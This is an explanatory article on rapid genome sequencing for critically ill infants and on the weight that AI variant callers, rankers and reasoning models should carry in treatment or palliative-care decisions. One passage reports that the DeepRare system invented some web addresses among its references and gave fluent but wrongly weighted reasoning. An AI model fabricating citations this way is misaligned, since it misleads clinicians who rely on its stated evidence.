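# How much authority AI genome interpretation should have over treatment or palliative care for a critically ill child

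## What happens between a blood sample and a treatment decision?

Genome interpretation means finding which one or two of the millions of differences between a person's DNA and the reference sequence cause an illness. Hospitals increasingly use it for children in intensive care with unexplained illnesses. Rapid genome sequencing, which reads and interprets the whole genome in days or less instead of weeks, can lead doctors to a drug that works. It can also reveal an incurable disease, and then parents and doctors may have to discuss ending life support. Laboratories now use artificial intelligence (AI), broadly defined as software that learns from data, in most steps of their work. How much weight its output should carry depends first on which step it is used in and who can still check the output.

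Most published experience comes from newborns and infants. The hospitals tested whole sequencing programmes that included AI tools, and few researchers have tested the AI itself at the bedside. Any claim about a ten-year-old, or about different software, is an extrapolation.

### From admission to sample

Suppose a five-day-old girl's seizures continue after the first drugs, and she has no infection and nothing in the birth explains them. Her doctors suspect a monogenic disorder, which is caused by a fault in a single gene. The National's *Rapid genetic sequencing introduced for critically ill children in Dubai* (2026) lists persistent seizures among the signs that trigger sequencing at Al Jalila Children's Hospital, along with very low muscle tone, abnormal electrical activity in the brain and a family history of genetic disease. *Diagnostic genomic sequencing in critically ill children*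 (Auber, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reprints a Californian insurer's 2019 criteria, which add an abnormal response to standard therapy and exclude children with an ordinary explanation, such as prematurity alone or an infection that responds to treatment. Using similarly broad criteria, five Californian hospitals found 190 eligible infants among 4,300 intensive care admissions in the first year of life, about 4%.

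Some early programmes gave the sickest children lower priority. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, Mestek-Boukhibar, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Paediatric Sequencing (RaPS)*, prioritised children who were unlikely to die imminently. They suggested slower tests for the others, which could still give parents an explanation and inform later genetic counselling. The study therefore partly left out the children for whom decisions about life support were most urgent.

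The analysis describes the girl's signs with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary that lets software compare them with the signs of known diseases. A clinician can pick the terms by hand, or software can extract them from the electronic health record. This extraction is the first step where AI can be used. A sign that the software misses or misreads will distort every later comparison.

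Her parents give blood too. This "trio" testing shows at once whether the girl inherited a variant or it arose new in her (a *de novo* variant), and whether two variants in the same gene came from different parents. In London, trio testing was a condition of entry, which sometimes caused delays because a parent was not there to consent or give blood. Parents also chose whether to hear about secondary findings, meaning variants unrelated to the present illness. Auber and colleagues summarise a survey of 117 families from a Californian trial in which more than 90% of parents felt adequately informed, even though they had to consent while their child was critically ill.

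### Is the variant there, and does it explain the illness?

Technicians extract the DNA, prepare it and load it on a sequencer. *Nanopore long-read sequencing for the critically ill facilitates ultrarapid diagnostics* (Smits, Ferraro and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, where the machines drew long strands of DNA through tiny pores and recorded the changes in electrical current. A neural network turns the current into DNA letters. Other software aligns the letters with a reference sequence, with 30 to 40 readings covering a typical position. Programs known as variant callers then list the places where the child's DNA differs from the reference. One of the callers used in Rotterdam, Clair3, is also a neural network.

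A variant call, in the strict sense, is a claim that a difference is present in the DNA. If anyone doubts it, the laboratory can test the DNA again by another method, which usually settles the matter.

Callers sometimes miss changes in the DNA. The London team's sequencing missed a repeated stretch in the gene *EIF4A3*, which another group found. In Rotterdam, a newborn with malformations of the heart and gullet had lost about 14,000 letters from the gene *EFTUD2*. The caller missed this loss, but standard tests found it. The rapid analysis did find a single-letter change on the same copy of the gene. That change had enough evidence to count as likely pathogenic until the larger loss was found. The diagnosis was the same because both changes are in one gene. But from the rapid result alone, the laboratory could have blamed the wrong change, and Smits and colleagues list "termination of treatment"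 as the effect on this child's care. The laboratory later added a second caller for large changes, SVision-pro, an AI tool that uses a neural network and made up for this shortcoming in the conventional software.

Used loosely, "variant call" means the much bigger claim that the difference explains the illness. Making that claim requires filtering the variants first, and the London trios had an average of 5.8 million each. The team kept variants that at most 0.5% of people in population databases carry, that probably damage a protein and that fit a pattern of inheritance. They searched separately for recessive variants that healthy carriers often have. They began with genes already linked to the child's signs, and all ten of their diagnoses came from that first pass.

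In Rotterdam, a program called Exomiser ranked the variants by combining the child's signs with scores from several prediction tools. These included AlphaMissense and SpliceAI, two neural networks that estimate whether a variant is harmful. The ranking largely determined which variants laboratory specialists and clinicians judged. They reviewed the reported variants that were in the top 50 genes or had a combined score above 0.75, plus any gene the referring geneticist requested.

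Three other Rotterdam patients show how this can go wrong, or seem to:

- An infant with low platelets and poor growth had a causative variant in *SAMD9*. The callers had found it. Exomiser did not prioritise it, probably because the prediction tools rated it harmless.
- A bug in the Exomiser pipeline hid a second diagnosis, in the gene *IRF2BPL*, in an infant who was losing motor skills.
- In a newborn with underdeveloped lungs, a *BCAP31* variant dropped out because its disease did not match the recorded signs. The team classed it as an incidental finding, so the ranking was arguably right.

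In all three cases, the variant was in the data, but its meaning was uncertain. A second laboratory method would only have confirmed that the variant was present. Most disputes over AI variant calls are also about what a variant means, and sequencing the sample again cannot resolve them.

AI can also help by suggesting a diagnosis for people to check. Another Rotterdam newborn had a blocked nasal passage, an eye defect and a misplaced kidney. A classifier that reads chemical marks on DNA matched him to CHARGE syndrome, a disorder of several organs, before the variant callers had produced their list. The team went straight to the responsible gene, *CHD7*, and found the variant within 48 hours.

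### Five classes of certainty

Suppose the girl's analysis finds a rare variant in *KCNQ2*, a gene for a potassium channel in nerve cells. Its rarity proves little, since everyone has roughly 100 *de novo* variants in the genome, as Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) point out in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, the joint standard of two American professional bodies. The laboratory must weigh the variant against the patient's history, examinations and earlier tests, and Richards and colleagues consider it reasonable for a laboratory to refuse to sequence a genome without that information.

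Their standard sorts variants into five classes. Laboratories collect evidence such as how common the variant is, whether it is inherited along with the disease in families, what it does to the protein in an experiment and what computer programs predict. A newer version of the method gives each piece of evidence points. On the scale in teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026), very strong evidence of harm adds 8 points, strong 4, moderate 2 and supporting 1, while evidence of harmlessness subtracts points.

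| Class | Points | Use in care under the 2015 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | Can inform decisions, where possible with other clinical information |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | Can inform decisions when combined with other evidence of the disease |
| Uncertain significance (VUS) | 0 to 5 | Not for clinical decisions; try to resolve it |
| Likely benign | −1 to −5 | With other information, not the cause |
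| Benign | −6 or less | Not the cause |

A *KCNQ2* variant from Rotterdam scored 11 points, which makes it pathogenic. It received 4 points for being *de novo*, 2 for lying in a critical region of the protein, 2 for being absent or extremely rare in population databases, and 2 for affecting a position where another change was already known to be harmful. Computer prediction, the AI-type evidence, added 1. The *SAMD9* variant scored 6, just enough for likely pathogenic, based only on its *de novo* origin (4) and rarity (2). Without the parents' blood, it would have scored 2 and been classed as a VUS.

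Zero points correspond to a probability of about 10% that the variant causes disease (odds of 1 to 9), six points to about 90% (9 to 1), and ten points to over 99%, so each point slightly more than doubles the odds. But Richards and colleagues called the 90% line for "likely" arbitrary, and noted that most variants lack the data for a true probability. They chose 90%, although an international cancer agency used 95%, because they judged that clinicians and patients would tolerate slightly more error. They were considering genetic testing in general, and a family deciding about a ventilator might reasonably tolerate less. The percentage also covers only whether the variant can cause disease at all, so deciding whether it accounts for this girl's seizures requires a further judgement.

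A successor to the 2015 standard that makes the points official was still in preparation in March 2026, according to *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026). ClinGen, a consortium that curates evidence on genes and variants, marks its pilot calculator as not intended for clinical use.

### Why a VUS should not steer care

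Richards and colleagues wrote that doctors should not use a VUS in clinical decision-making, though they may watch the patient more closely for the disease while they try to resolve the variant. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), puts the probability that a VUS is causal anywhere between 10% and 90%. When laboratories do reclassify a VUS, it moves towards benign in 75% to 95% of cases. A doctor who treats a VUS as the answer will therefore usually be wrong, and may stop looking for the real cause. Families whose ancestry is poorly represented in genetic databases face this risk more often, because laboratories have less data to compare their variants with and so report more VUS.

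Still, Mighton and colleagues recommend that laboratories report a VUS when the patient is ill and the gene fits the symptoms. Many causal variants are unique to one family, and only the family's doctors can arrange the parental testing or enzyme assay that would show whether the variant is the cause. The intensive care team will therefore sometimes have a result that it should investigate but not base treatment decisions on. When it announced the statement, ACMG (2026) listed VUS among the most frequently misunderstood parts of genetic testing. The new guidance encourages laboratories to split the class into low, middle and high, so that clinicians know which variants are worth investigating. A "VUS-high" is still a VUS, though, and being ranked first by an AI tool does not change a variant's class.

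### Sign-out, confirmation and the clock

A qualified person takes responsibility for each result before it leaves the laboratory. The 2015 standard by Richards and colleagues recommends an accredited laboratory and a board-certified molecular geneticist or equivalent. In London, at least two clinical geneticists met with scientists, and with the referring doctors when available, to agree on each candidate. The 2015 standard also advises laboratories to leave individual computer scores and words like "damaging" out of reports, since doctors unfamiliar with the programs' limits would probably misread them.

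For pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants, the standard recommends confirmation by an independent method. The London team confirmed the finding with Sanger sequencing, an older technique that reads one short stretch of DNA at a time. The Rotterdam team relied on its standard tests, which took an average of 18.4 days from sample to result, compared with 5.3 days for the rapid genome. Doctors can therefore receive a provisional result well before it is confirmed. If it leads them to give a vitamin or change a drug, they can reverse that decision later, but they cannot reverse a move to palliative care once the child has died.

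Genome testing has become much faster, but published times are measured from different starting points, and definitions vary. Cianflone, Coppola and colleagues (2025), in *Point of Care Testing, Rapid Next Generation Sequencing and Artificial Intelligence*, use "ultra-rapid" to mean one to three days, while Smits and colleagues use it for up to five. The fastest hospital figure comes from Boston, where Wojcik, Larkin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Same-Day Genome Sequencing in the Critical Care Setting*, sequenced seven newborns on a prototype machine.

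| Programme | What the clock measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2015–2017 (Mestek-Boukhibar and colleagues) | Start of DNA preparation to provisional result, 14 families | Fastest 4 days, median about 8 |
| Germany, from 2022 (Auber and colleagues) | Sample arrival to preliminary result | Mean 2.9 days |
| Rotterdam, 2024–2025 (Smits and colleagues) | Sample arrival to result, 26 patients | Mean 5.3 days, range 2.0 to 10.8 |
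| Dubai, 2026 (The National) | Routine test | 3 to 4 days |
| Boston, 2025 (Wojcik and colleagues) | Sample arrival to report, research only | Fastest 6 hours 47 minutes |

The Boston team returned none of its results to the doctors, and all seven infants already had care plans. An accredited laboratory's parallel tests confirmed every finding, which is encouraging, but the study covered only seven infants and only two of the results were positive. Tran's *Record Breaking DNA Sequencing Technology Could Transform Newborn Care* reports an even shorter record, under four hours, for a reference sample. Ordinary patients still wait at least two days, and more often over five, according to the Broad Institute's *Broad Clinical Labs sets new GUINNESS WORLD RECORDS™ title*.

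In Boston the chemistry took nearly four hours on average, while the sequencing run and the variant calling each took under 25 minutes. In Rotterdam, analysis and interpretation took 1.6 days on average and ranged from half an hour to more than four and a half days. Cianflone and colleagues call interpretation a major bottleneck and describe a shortage of specialists who can do it. As the machines get faster, human judgement takes up a larger share of the wait, and hospitals will be tempted to cut the time spent on it.

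### What the parents and doctors can choose

The girl's report shows a pathogenic variant in *KCNQ2*. One of the Boston newborns had seizures and a variant in the same gene, and Wojcik and colleagues note that the resulting epilepsy responds to sodium-channel blockers, a common type of anti-seizure drug. The Rotterdam newborn with the eleven-point variant had a severe form. He received the drug vigabatrin, which had no specific effect, and treatment was then ended. The parents cannot tell from the name of the gene alone which course their daughter's illness will take.

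Somebody may mention palliative care at this meeting, or preferably before it. Palliative care aims at comfort and quality of life by relieving pain, breathlessness and seizures and by supporting the family. Many parents hear the phrase as "giving up", but a child can have palliative care from her first day in intensive care, alongside every treatment meant to save her. Redirection of care, by contrast, changes the main goal from prolonging life to comfort, and it often involves ending life support. In *3-hour genome sequencing and targeted analysis to rapidly assess genetic risk*, Zalusky, Gustafson and colleagues name informed decisions about such goals among the purposes of rapid testing.

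Doctors withhold life support when they do not start it, for example when they agree not to put the girl back on a ventilator if her breathing fails again. They withdraw it when they stop it after it has begun. Many medical ethicists consider the two morally equal, because the same reason justifies both: the treatment does not benefit the child. A practical argument for allowing withdrawal is that doctors who felt unable to stop treatment would hesitate to start it in doubtful cases, and some children who might have recovered would die. Many clinicians and parents still find withdrawal much harder, because death follows a visible act, and some religious traditions allow withholding but forbid withdrawal.

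A time-limited trial eases this difficulty. Parents and doctors agree to continue life support for a set period, decide in advance what would count as improvement, and meet again at the end. The wait for a genome result is an obvious length for the trial, but the result should not be the only criterion. In Rotterdam, 15 of the 26 patients received no diagnosis from the rapid test, and a family in that position still needs a way to decide. The criteria should also include changes in the child's condition, such as whether her seizures ease and whether she breathes on her own.

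### Who decides today

The laboratory is responsible for classifying the variant. Under the 2015 standard, its report should not give treatment advice for the individual patient. The clinical geneticist judges whether the disease fits the child, and the intensive care doctors judge which treatments they can responsibly offer. The parents consent or refuse on the child's behalf. If they and the doctors cannot agree, the hospital may seek a second opinion or consult an ethics committee, which usually only advises. A court can impose a decision. Auber and colleagues mention automated systems that both interpret variants and recommend treatments, two jobs that the standard keeps separate.

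Parents may choose among the medically acceptable options for their child, a range that clinical ethicists call the zone of parental discretion. They need not pick the option that the doctors think best. A choice falls outside the zone if it would expose the child to serious harm that another available option would avoid. If the girl's outlook is bleak but uncertain, both continuing intensive care and switching to comfort care may fall within the zone, and two loving families could choose differently.

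A genetic result can change which choices fall within that zone. One Rotterdam newborn turned out to have cobalamin C deficiency, a disorder of vitamin B12 metabolism, and received targeted treatment. Parents who refused such a treatment would probably be outside the zone. Conversely, doctors may stop offering long-term ventilation after a diagnosis they regard as uniformly fatal, and parents who want it will have to fight for it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the family has lost a legitimate choice, and neither they nor the doctors may have any way of noticing the error.

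## How do AI systems judge a variant, and how often are they right?

The risk of such an error depends partly on the software, and a laboratory may use several kinds of AI to analyze the same child's DNA. Callers determine whether a variant is present, and effect predictors estimate how much damage it does. Rankers order the child's variants by how well they explain her signs. The newest systems are reasoning language models, which use the technology behind chatbots to write out an argument for a particular diagnosis. Most of these programs attach a number to their output, but what the number means varies by program.

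| Kind of system | What goes in | What comes out | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller (DeepVariant) | Overlapping readings of the child's DNA | A list of variants | The chance that the call is wrong |
| Effect predictor (AlphaMissense, popEVE, AlphaGenome) | One DNA change and the sequence around it | An estimate of damage | A place on a scale, which needs calibrating |
| Ranker (Fabric GEM) | All the child's variants and her signs | An ordered list of genes | How strongly the evidence favours each gene |
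| Reasoning language model (o3, DeepRare) | Signs, variants and sometimes clinical notes | A proposed diagnosis with reasons | The model's own confidence, if it gives any |

### Callers

*AI in Variant Analysis* (Wilk, Taluri and colleagues, 2026) credits AI callers such as Google's DeepVariant with reducing manual filtering. DeepVariant first looks for positions where some of the child's readings differ from the reference. For each position, it stacks the overlapping readings into a kind of picture, with one row per reading and extra layers for the reliability of each letter. A neural network designed for images then estimates how likely the child is to have no copies of the variant, one copy or two. The most likely answer goes into the variant list with a quality score. A score of 20 means a 1 in 100 chance of error, and 30 means 1 in 1,000.

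If about half of 35 readings of the girl's *KCNQ2* gene show the changed letter, a caller will rarely get that wrong. Callers are less reliable on structural variants (large deletions, duplications and rearrangements), which account for about 20% of the diagnoses in newborn intensive care. *Artificial intelligence enables comprehensive genome interpretation and nomination of candidate diagnoses* (De La Vega, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical share of false alarms for these variants at 20% to 30% when the sequencer reads DNA in short pieces.

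### Effect predictors

Most effect predictors deal with missense variants, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another. AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, takes the protein's sequence and the proposed swap and produces a score from 0 to 1. Its developers started from AlphaFold, their system for predicting protein shapes, and trained it to distinguish variants that are common in humans and other primates, and so probably harmless, from variants that nobody has observed. They label a variant "likely pathogenic" above 0.564 and "likely benign" below 0.34. Laboratories use the same terms for their own classes, but AlphaMissense's labels don't take into account the child's signs or her parents' DNA.

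A score of 0.9 may also mean different things in different genes. Orenbuch, Kollasch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deep generative modeling of the human proteome* that existing predictors work less well outside known disease genes because their scores are not calibrated across all human proteins. The researchers' model, popEVE, puts variants from every gene on one scale. It combines data on which changes have persisted at the same position in other species with data on how much the gene varies among living people. It gives a damaging change a more severe score if the gene hardly varies in the population.

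*New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis*, from the Broad Institute, reports that popEVE distinguished patients with severe developmental disorders from healthy controls, and variants likely to cause death in childhood from those likely to cause death in adulthood. The researchers were sorting variants into groups, so a severe score does not predict what will happen to an individual child, even if it comes up in a conversation about life support.

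Fewer than 2% of the genome's letters code for protein. AlphaGenome, another Google DeepMind model, also covers the rest. It takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how cells use them, including which genes are active and where cells cut and rejoin the RNA copied from a gene. The user runs it with and without the variant and compares the two predictions. They might show that the variant lowers one gene's activity in nerve cells, but AlphaGenome does not predict whether a drop of that size would make a child ill.

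### What a prediction is worth in points

Laboratories convert a predictor's score into points before they use it to classify a variant. Under the 2015 standard by Richards and colleagues, all computer predictions together count as one piece of supporting evidence, worth 1 point. ClinGen has since recommended calibrating each predictor on variants whose effect is known. After calibration, a very high score from one of the better tools can count as strong evidence, worth 4 points.

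The calculation starts from the 10% probability at zero points, or odds of 1 to 9, which the points then multiply:

odds = (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 350^(points ÷ 8)

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

With 4 points, the multiplier is 350 to the power of one half, or about 18.7. The odds become 18.7 ÷ 9, or 2.08 to 1, and the probability is 2.08 ÷ 3.08, about 0.68. The other rows work the same way.

| Points | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the variant causes disease | Class |
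|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.19 | VUS |
| 4 | 18.7 | 0.68 | VUS |
| 5 | 38.9 | 0.81 | VUS |
| 6 | 80.9 | 0.90 | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 1,514 | 0.99 | Pathogenic |

A predictor's score therefore cannot move a variant out of the uncertain class by itself, even at 4 points. But the Rotterdam laboratory gave 2 more points for rarity, and a total of 6 is enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic without any evidence from the family or from an experiment. ClinGen now advises giving rarity only 1 point, which would leave the variant at 5 points, with an 81% probability of being pathogenic. Multiplying the odds also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. AlphaMissense was trained partly on how common variants are, so a laboratory that adds points for both its score and rarity may be counting the same fact twice.

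The 10% starting point is a convention as well. If the variant came from a very wide search, in which perhaps 1 candidate in 100 is harmful, the same 6 points would give a probability of only 45%. Laboratories don't yet share one set of rules, so two of them can give the same AI score different weights.

### Fabric GEM in critically ill infants

De La Vega and colleagues tested Fabric GEM, a commercial ranker, mostly on newborns in intensive care. GEM takes a list of the child's variants and her signs, coded as Human Phenotype Ontology terms. It infers her sex and probable ancestry from the DNA, rechecks the quality of the variant calls and searches for large deletions and duplications that the caller may have missed. It then combines three kinds of evidence for each gene: estimates of damage, any earlier classification in the public database ClinVar, and how well the gene fits the child's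 signs and the way the disease is inherited. A very damaging *de novo* variant can still score low if, for example, the gene causes disease only when both copies are faulty.

GEM compares the hypothesis that the variant damages the gene and explains the illness with the hypothesis that it does neither. The score is the logarithm of the odds between them. A score of 0 means the evidence favours neither hypothesis, 1 means 10 to 1 in favour of the first, and 2 means 100 to 1. De La Vega and colleagues call a score between 1 and 2 "strong" support and anything above 2 "decisive".

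In a test on 119 children from Rady Children's Hospital in San Diego whose diagnoses were already known, GEM ranked the correct gene first or second in 92% of cases and in the top ten in 97%. The next best ranker, Phevor, did so in 59% and 73%. Exomiser, the ranker used in Rotterdam, did not list the correct gene in 18 cases. GEM did better partly because the other programs could not properly rank structural variants. In 17 of the 20 children whose illness was caused by a structural variant, GEM ranked that variant first.

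GEM saves experts a great deal of work. De La Vega and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 50 to 100 hours to review the roughly 100 variants in an average case, and in practice people look at about 10. With GEM, a median of three genes per child scored above 0.69, the cutoff the team suggested for a first review. Stephen Kingsmore, who heads Rady's genomics institute and co-wrote the GEM paper, said that interpretation could take as little as an hour with GEM, compared with an average of a day without it (Borfitz, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence Aiding Human Interpretation Of Sequenced Genomes*).

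GEM may do somewhat worse on new patients. Experts had already solved all 119 cases. About 70% of the causal variants were in ClinVar as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and when the team removed the ClinVar data, the share of causal genes that GEM ranked in its top ten fell from 97% to 88%. Fabric Genomics, which sells GEM, employed some of the authors, and Borfitz reports that Rady supplied cases to train the algorithm. A second group of 60 patients from five other centres is probably a fairer test, and GEM did almost as well on them. But these patients came mostly from genetics clinics, and none had an illness caused by a structural variant.

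De La Vega and colleagues also shuffled the signs among the children, so that each child had other children's signs, and GEM still ranked the correct gene in the top ten in 98% of cases. They conclude that GEM works despite errors in the medical record. But the ranking may instead have depended mainly on the DNA and on ClinVar, with the signs adding little. That would be less reassuring for a child whose variant nobody has described before.

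Finding the correct gene also does not always identify the disease. Of 100 candidate genes in the Rady group, 58 are linked to two or more disorders. GEM scores diseases separately and ranked the right one first in 75% of cases. When it had to choose between disorders of the same gene, its accuracy was only 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *KCNQ2* is linked to more than one disorder, and the girl's parents most need to know which one she has.

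### The o3 study

In June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI published a test of a general-purpose language model, o3 Deep Research, in *NEJM AI*. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the model received anonymous data on each patient: signs, age, gender, sometimes a clinician's notes, and a table of variants that other software had already filtered. The table showed each variant's rarity, predicted effect, ClinVar class and signal quality in the available family members. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and give its reasons.

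The team first tried this on solved cases, running each case twice. The model found the correct gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases with various rare conditions (94%) and in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases (79%). In 15 cases with long-read genomes, it identified the correct gene every time but found both disease-causing copies in only 12. The researchers also used the solved cases to refine their prompts, so the model would probably do worse on new cases.

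Researchers then applied the model to 376 cases that specialists had analysed without reaching a diagnosis. Its suggestions led to diagnoses in 18 of them (4.8%).

| Group | Diagnoses | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |

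A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if at least two reviewers examined it, the variant qualified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, an accredited laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team returned the result to the family. Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, which somebody elsewhere had already made but which were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11 were new, or 2.9% of the cases. The rediscoveries still have some value, because a hospital whose record is missing a diagnosis has the same problem as one with no diagnosis.

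The model sometimes did more than rank variants. In a child with early psychosis, it linked a run of poor-quality calls on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and developmental problems. It proposed a 22q11.2 deletion, which was not in the variant table, and further sequencing confirmed it.

But the study offers intensive care doctors only limited guidance. It was retrospective, and none of its groups came from intensive care. One patient, Kyra, had developed muscle weakness at nine and received her diagnosis shortly before her 28th birthday. Her case was less urgent than that of a newborn on a ventilator. The researchers also did not measure how many wrong suggestions specialists had to rule out for each right one, or whether patients' care changed. OpenAI states that the study is not evidence for using its models to diagnose disease. The researchers did not test the models OpenAI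 has released since o3.

### DeepRare and its rivals

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system developed in Shanghai. A language model uses other programs, including Exomiser, to standardise the patient's signs, search the literature, look for similar cases and analyse the variants. The model drafts a list of diseases, searches again for evidence for or against each one, and starts over if the evidence supports none of them. The user receives a ranked list with reasons and references.

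Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on patients at two Chinese hospitals who had had their exomes, the protein-coding parts of the genome, sequenced. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 69.1% of 168 cases at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser alone. At a children's hospital in Hunan, DeepRare did so in 63.6% of 162 cases and Exomiser in 58.0%, a difference of about nine children. Without the genetic data, DeepRare's accuracy dropped to 39.9% at Xinhua and 33.3% in Hunan.

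The team also compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. DeepRare's first answer was right in 64.4% of 163 cases, and the physicians' in 54.6%. Both worked only from a list of signs that software had extracted from outpatient notes. The physicians could not examine the child, question the parents or see a genetic result, so the comparison doesn't show how accurately they would diagnose a child at the bedside.

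Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. They gave seven language models the signs of 5,213 published patients, without any DNA data. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser. Some of these researchers helped to develop Exomiser, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the two results fit together fairly well, because Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone was right in 26.1% of cases on five public datasets, and that DeepRare's tools raised this to 54.7%. Most of the improvement came from the tools and searching, so a hospital that types a child's signs into an ordinary chatbot should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

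*aiDIVA*, which combines a language model with conventional rankers, warns that putting all of a patient's coding variants into the prompt often makes the model's answers worse. Other software therefore selects plausible variants first, and any variant it discards never reaches the model.

DeepRare's written reasons make its diagnoses easier to check, within limits. Ten specialists reviewed the references for 180 cases and judged 95.4% of them accurate and relevant. Some of the bad references were web addresses that the model had made up. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026) presents this result as agreement on the reasoning, but a wrong diagnosis can also have real and relevant references. Zhao and colleagues also examined 200 cases in which the right disease was not among the top five. In 41% of these, the reasoning was logical but gave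 the wrong weight to particular signs, and in another 38.5% DeepRare chose a disease that closely resembles the right one. A busy doctor could easily miss such mistakes because the argument reads well.

Much less evidence is available for OneGenome, a Chinese open-source system that combines Genos, a model of DNA sequences, with a language model. NDTV reports that OneGenome's developers claim it beat general-purpose AI and conventional gene models in several tests, but the report gives no accuracy figures and notes that the system still needs independent evaluation.

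### Why a high rank is not a probability

A ranked list of variants always has a first entry, even if the child has no genetic disease. Tests on solved cases don't reveal this problem, because each of those lists contains a correct answer.

De La Vega and colleagues also ran GEM on 14 children whose genomes had given no diagnosis. They considered only genes that scored at least 1.5, which means odds of more than 30 to 1. GEM did well on ten of the children, giving none of their genes a score that high. The other four had seven such genes between them, and after review only one led to a likely diagnosis. If the odds had been accurate for these children, nearly all seven should have been right. The sample is tiny, and De La Vega and colleagues intend the scores to guide reviewers, not to settle the diagnosis. But a doctor who reads "30 to 1" as the odds of being right would be badly misled.

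The one likely diagnosis was a variant in *SRP54*, a gene linked to a blood disorder. Its GEM score of 1.76 means odds of about 58 to 1. Under the laboratory standard, it was still a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). It received 2 points for rarity, 2 for its position in the protein and 1 for computer prediction, for a total of 5 points and a probability of 81%. The laboratory had no DNA from the father. Testing his blood could settle more than a better algorithm would, because if the variant proved to be new in the child, this would add 2 points and raise the probability to about 95%, or likely pathogenic.

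Cutoffs can mislead in a similar way. *The impact of damaging epilepsy and cardiac genetic variant burden*, a study of sudden death in young people, labelled variants "GEM-damaging" if they scored 0.69 or more, on the grounds that this cutoff had recovered 95% of the true causes in critically ill newborns. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the variants that pass are true causes. With a median of three genes per newborn above the cutoff, usually at least two of them are not.

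Language models have the same weakness. In the o3 study, the model rated its own confidence, and the team took the lowest rating for each case. These ratings averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for cases where the model was wrong or found no answer. The gap helped reviewers decide where to start, but these are only averages, and OpenAI says the scores were not calibrated probabilities. To calibrate them, researchers would have to collect many answers with a confidence of, say, 85, for the kind of patient doctors will use the tool on, and count how many were right. The reviewers could also see the scores, and automation bias may have made them more lenient towards confident answers.

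### From solved cases to the next patient

An AI system will do better on variants that somebody has already classified. In tests, *aiDIVA* ranked the causal variant in its top three in 97.4% of older solved cases, most of which involved variants already recorded in ClinVar or a similar database. It did so in 93.3% of newer cases, whose variants were in neither database when the developers trained the system. A version that uses no information from either database reached 83.9%, which the developers consider the realistic figure for novel variants. Critically ill children often have *de novo* variants that nobody has seen before, so the 83.9% figure may be the most relevant to them.

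The published accuracy figures for GEM, DeepRare and o3 all come from past cases. Hospitals also use such tools for current patients. By October 2021, according to Borfitz, Rady had run GEM on about 1,000 cases that year, mainly as an addition to manual interpretation. In one of Rady's cases, which *Autosomal Recessive Infantile Hyaline Fibromatosis* describes, the team reviewed variants with a GEM score of 0 or more and found the cause in the gene *ANTXR2*, with a score of about 4.7. One successful case doesn't give an error rate. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) also cautions that DeepRare's clinical impact "remains to be proven". A prospective test in intensive care would record the AI's answer before anyone knew the diagnosis, follow every child, including those without a result, and count wrong leads as well as right ones. It would also need a comparison group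 whose doctors worked without the AI.

### What the systems miss, and what a negative result means

Each tool can miss some kinds of variant. AlphaMissense and popEVE cover only changes to proteins, and BIST's *AI learns from the tree of life to support rare disease diagnosis* stresses that many other kinds of mutation exist. Exome sequencing leaves out most of the genome before any AI analyses the data. GEM missed a small deletion of about 4,000 letters when it had to find structural variants without a separate caller. The o3 researchers did not systematically evaluate structural variants, repeated stretches that have grown too long, changes deep inside the non-coding parts of genes, or mosaic variants, which only some of the child's cells carry. The model did infer one large deletion, but one case doesn't show how often it would find others.

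Negative results are common even with good sequencing. In *Evaluating genome sequencing strategies*, researchers sequenced the whole genomes of 335 patients, most of them under 20, along with their parents. They found a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in 36.1% of the patients. The rest may have had an illness with another cause, a variant the test could not detect, or a variant nobody could yet interpret.

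Suppose that before the test the girl's doctors thought she had a 50% chance of having a monogenic disease, and that sequencing finds the cause in 70% of children with such a disease. If her result is negative, the chance that she has one is still 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.50), or about 23%. These inputs are invented, but with any realistic numbers a negative result lowers the probability without bringing it near zero. It does not mean she will recover, and it is not by itself a reason to end intensive care.

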